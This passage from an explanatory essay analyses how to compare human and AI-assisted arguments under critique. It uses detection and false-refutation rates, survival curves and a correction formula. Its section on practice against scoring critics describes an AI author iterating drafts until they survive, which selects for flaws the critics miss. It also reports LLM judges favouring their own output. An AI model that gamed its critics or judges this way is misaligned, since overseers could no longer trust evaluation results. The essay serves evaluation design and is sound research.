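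The reviewers may have been reacting to other faults in those papers, since nobody assigned AI text at random. But if suspicion works this way, it would mostly raise *d*, because reviewers would be harsher only on work that deserved it. The AI reviewers' penalty for declared AI authorship looks more like a rise in *f*. A rise in either lowers the survival rate of AI-assisted work, so an organiser can't tell from that rate alone whether the critics were thorough or prejudiced.

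Fluent prose might have the opposite effect. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers scored AI-written papers above human-written ones. For the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps, human judges preferred the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI paper in 33.3%. The sample is small, and choosing the largest gaps tends to select the reviewers' worst mistakes.

Sharma and colleagues also seemed at first to find favouritism. Reviews written with AI help gave higher scores than purely human reviews, and the gap was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers than for others. When they compared reviews of the same paper, that 0.38-point difference shrank to about 0.10 and was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that AI-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers in general, and that a larger share of the AI-assisted papers were weak.

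Critics who are equally lenient toward both groups still understate the difference in quality between them. With *f* at 0 and the same *d* for both groups, the gap in survival is *d* times the gap in soundness. If 60% of human arguments and 30% of AI-assisted ones are sound, critics with a *d* of 0.9 produce a gap of 27 percentage points, while critics with a *d* of 0.3 produce a gap of 9.

Length matters partly because critics must divide their time among claims. In five hours, a critic can spend 30 minutes on each claim of a ten-claim argument, but only 10 minutes on each claim of a thirty-claim argument. If finding the flaw takes the same work on its claim in both cases, λ is two thirds lower for the longer argument and *d* drops from 0.78 to 0.39. A longer argument also has more places to go wrong, so it may be less likely to be sound. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) lists length among the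 known biases of AI judges but gives no figure, and it is unclear how much length or fluency changes survival.

### AI critics and their own model's text

A model that helps to write an argument and then attacks it may favour its own work. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies greatly overstated this bias. Those studies counted how often a judge preferred its own wrong or inferior answer to a better one. But a model that got a question wrong may also be a poor judge of other answers to it. To control for this, the researchers replaced the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model and asked again. On average, this control accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference. On one set of open-ended tasks, however, a Gemma model still favoured its own inferior answers by 23 percentage points.

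Telling a judge who wrote something may bias its scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each pick 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then rate one another's selections from 1 to 7. The elements were ready-made sentences, so the judges couldn't recognise a model's writing style. Without labels, the judges showed no overall preference for their own selections once the researchers had controlled for quality and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar marks. With labels, selections described as the judge's own averaged 4.9 and those described as another model's averaged 4.5, regardless of which model had made them. Rating story elements is very different from judging arguments about deception, but neither task has an answer key that could correct the judge.

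An impartial critic can still share the author's blind spots. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by an AI model. A fresh session of the same model did about as well as the best reviewer from another company, but they found partly different errors. Together, one review from each caught 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model caught 42.7%. Two reviews by the other company's model were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the benefit may have come from that model's skill. Song also excluded one set of reviews of doubtful origin, and the remaining same-model records contain no raw output, so this is weak evidence.

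The critic should at least start in a new session. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fail to correct errors in their own output, even though they correct the same errors in text from an outside source.

### Practice against the scoring critics

An author who can run the scoring critics privately can submit an argument only after it has survived them several times. Human authors could do this too, but it is much easier for an AI system. Biswas and colleagues note that automated research systems already write, criticise and revise papers in a loop.

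If critics catch 78% of flawed arguments, an author with ten flawed drafts has about a 92% chance of finding at least one that survives a practice round (1 − 0.78¹⁰). If the critics missed its flaw by chance, they may well catch it in the official round, and the author has gained little. But the draft will survive again if they never notice that kind of flaw. Practice therefore selects for flaws that the critics consistently miss, and it can let an author win more often while being right less often, as the experiments with programs showed.

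Practice can also make arguments better. If a practice critic points out that a model might pick up long-range goals from human text, the author can address the problem before submitting. *LLM-REVal* simulated cycles of review and revision, and a check found improvement on 81 of the 174 issues that rewriting could have fixed, so the reviewers' higher scores partly reflected real improvement. The study doesn't separate gains that only a familiar reviewer would credit from gains that any reviewer would.

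The organiser can test whether practising against the critics raised a group's survival rate by holding back some critics that no author has had access to. If the group does much worse against them than against equally skilled critics it could practise on, practice partly explains its original survival rate. AI critics are hard to hold back because authors may have access to the same model and guess the prompt. It may be more practical to let both groups practise against one set of critics with equal budgets, then score their arguments with another set.

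Replies can be unequal too. An AI author can answer forty critiques overnight, while a human author may only have time for the three most serious. Sharma and colleagues cite a finding that 75 to 81% of conference reviews stay the same after the authors respond, so replies may change only a minority of verdicts. That figure doesn't separate human replies from AI-written ones. The organiser can limit both groups to the same number and length of replies.

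### Matching the two groups

An organiser first needs a group of arguments written without AI, which may be difficult to find. Leysen and colleagues read the declarations of 160 ICLR submissions, and none reported using no AI. Asking authors not to use it may not be enough, judging by the reviewers who ignored the ban at ICML. If 22.5% of the "human" arguments were really AI-assisted, a true difference of 20 points between the groups would look like 15.5. Detection software can't reliably tell the two kinds of argument apart afterwards either. Kim and colleagues cite a test on 50,156 conference reviews in which detectors frequently labelled human writing as AI-written when a model had only polished it. The organiser may have to watch people write, or compare arguments written with different amounts of AI help.

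A matched comparison could then run as follows:

1. Both groups argue about the same questions, with the same maximum number of claims.
2. One AI model restyles every argument, and the authors check that it kept their meaning.
3. Critics get the same budget for each listed claim, and authors get the same allowance for replies.
4. Every critic attacks equal numbers of arguments from both groups, in random order and without knowing who wrote them.
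5. Fresh critics attack the survivors from both groups, again with equal budgets.
6. The organiser records how much effort the critics had spent when they found each decisive flaw.

Using the same critics for both groups removes a potentially large source of error. In the disclosure experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the 150 papers an average of 3.95 out of 10, while Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same papers 8.08. If one model had reviewed the human group and the other the AI-assisted group, the result would have depended almost entirely on which model reviewed which group. Using the same critics doesn't help if they treat the groups differently, for instance because they share the AI author's blind spots.

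A critique budget per claim is fairer than one per argument, but authors could then draw more scrutiny to their strong claims by splitting them, or reduce scrutiny of a weak claim by merging it with others. Spending the same number of hours on each claim also doesn't equalise *d*.

A model that restyles an argument might strengthen it by repairing a gap in the logic, or weaken it by dropping a necessary qualification. Restyling may also fail to hide whether an AI wrote the text. Cooper and colleagues could often tell when an AI model had written a critique, and some of the clues may lie in the choice of points, which restyling doesn't change. The judge in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* hardly changed its ratings of reworded critiques, so restyling may do little harm to the text but also fail to remove whatever influences the judge.

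The organiser can measure suspicion by copying the design of the disclosure experiment. The judge sees a note saying that an AI system wrote the text for a random half of the arguments in each group, and a note naming a human author for the rest. If human-written arguments survive less often with the AI note, the judge is penalising the label. Some of these notes would be false, so the judges should agree beforehand to an experiment that may mislead them, and the organiser should leave those verdicts out of the published scores.

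### Survival curves

A single survival rate depends on when the critics stopped. If the organiser has recorded when each argument fell, the results can instead form a curve of survival against effort. The table compares the original human group with two AI-assisted groups in which flaws are half as easy to find:

| Hours of critique | Human, 40% sound | AI-assisted, 40% sound | AI-assisted, 20% sound |
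|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 92% | 89% |
| 2 | 73% | 84% | 79% |
| 5 | 53% | 68% | 58% |
| 10 | 43% | 53% | 38% |
| 20 | 40% | 43% | 24% |

After five hours of critique, the AI-assisted group in the last column is ahead of the human group, although its arguments are only half as likely to be sound. By ten hours it has fallen behind. An organiser who stopped at five hours and published a single figure would have ranked the groups in the wrong order. Publishing the curve would at least have shown readers that the AI-assisted group was still losing arguments quickly.

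Critics rarely spend the same time on every argument, and the curve has to allow for that. Imagine that critics attack 100 arguments for an hour and refute 20. The budget then runs out for 40 of the survivors, and in the second hour the critics refute 8 of the other 40. It would be wrong to report that 72 of 100 survived two hours, since 40 of those got only one. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early, multiplies the survival rates for each hour:

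survival after two hours = (80 ÷ 100) × (32 ÷ 40) = 64%

This assumes that the arguments whose critique ended early were no stronger or weaker than the others. If critics gave up on the arguments that looked soundest, the estimate would be too low.

When *f* is 0, the curve levels off once the critics have found every flaw they can see. It settles at the share of sound arguments only if they can see every flaw. If a fifth of the flaws were invisible to them, the human curve would settle at 52% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2), and its shape would be the same as for a group in which 52% of the arguments were sound. If the judge sometimes accepts bad critiques, the curve never levels off, because the critics keep refuting sound arguments.

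### Correcting the survival rates

If the organiser knows *d* and *f*, the share of sound arguments can be worked out from the survival rate. Call the survival rate *S* and the share of sound arguments π. The survivors are the sound arguments that the judge didn't wrongly refute and the flawed ones that the critics didn't catch:

*S* = π(1 − *f*) + (1 − π)(1 − *d*)

Solving for π gives

π = (*S* − 1 + *d*) ÷ (*d* − *f*)

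Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the opening example, *f* is 0 and the calculation is:

- Human group: (0.534 − 1 + 0.777) ÷ 0.777 = 0.40
- AI-assisted group: (0.844 − 1 + 0.259) ÷ 0.259 = 0.40

The 31-point gap disappears. Removing it requires a separate *d* and *f* for each group, because every cause of unequal scrutiny changes one or both of them.

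The formula divides by *d* − *f*, so small errors change the result more when the critics are weak. With 100 arguments in each group, and *d* and *f* known exactly, the 95% confidence interval for π would run from about 27% to 53% for the human group and from about 13% to 67% for the AI-assisted group. If *f* were 0.1 rather than 0, the same survival rates would imply that 46% of the human arguments and 65% of the AI-assisted arguments were sound. Assuming *f* is 0 therefore gives the lowest possible estimate, if the other figures are right.

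The estimate becomes almost useless when *d* is close to *f*. If *d* is 0.3 and *f* is 0.2, a group in which 40% of the arguments are sound has a survival rate of 74%. If chance raises the observed rate to 77%, the formula estimates that 70% of the arguments are sound, and if chance lowers it to 71%, the estimate is 10%. When *d* equals *f*, the survival rate is the same whatever the share of sound arguments, so no correction can recover that share. *d* and *f* may be nearly equal for some AI reviewers. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review conference papers without human help, and it rated almost all of them 6 or 7 out of 10, whether they were good or bad.

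Small samples add to the uncertainty. If critics catch 5 of 20 planted flaws in AI-assisted arguments, the 95% confidence interval for *d* runs from about 0.09 to 0.49. At the upper end, a survival rate of 84% would mean that 68% of the arguments were sound. At the lower end, the formula gives a negative share, so the inputs can't all be right.

Planting more flaws would narrow that interval, but planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. Alharbi planted errors by finding and replacing text, for example changing a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in one place while the results still gave the original figure. Nearly every planted error left a contradiction that a critic could find elsewhere in the paper. An argument that relies throughout on a false assumption about how training works may contain no contradiction. Detection also depended heavily on the type of flaw, so an organiser could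 get almost any value of *d* by choosing which flaws to plant. With the ordinary prompt, Pixtral-Large caught about 70% of the invalid statistical claims, but neither model caught any of the reversed trends.

Comparisons between groups have a further problem: planted flaws can be equally easy to find in both groups even when natural flaws are not. In the earlier case, each group gets five hours and the natural flaws in AI-assisted work are half as easy to find. If planted flaws in both groups are as easy to find as the natural flaws in human work, the organiser will measure a *d* of 0.78 for each group. The formula then gives the correct 40% for the human group but 59% for the AI-assisted group. Practice makes this worse, because once an author has removed every flaw the critics can see, the remaining natural flaws are much harder to find than freshly planted ones.

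Natural flaws can provide a better estimate if the organiser is willing to pay for extra critique. Before the main round, the organiser picks a random sample from each group for a second, much longer attack by different critics. If the longer attack finds decisive flaws in 12 of 20 AI-assisted arguments, and the original critics had caught 4 of those, *d* is about 0.33 for that group. Like capture-recapture, this leaves out flaws that neither set of critics could find, and AI-assisted work may contain more of those.
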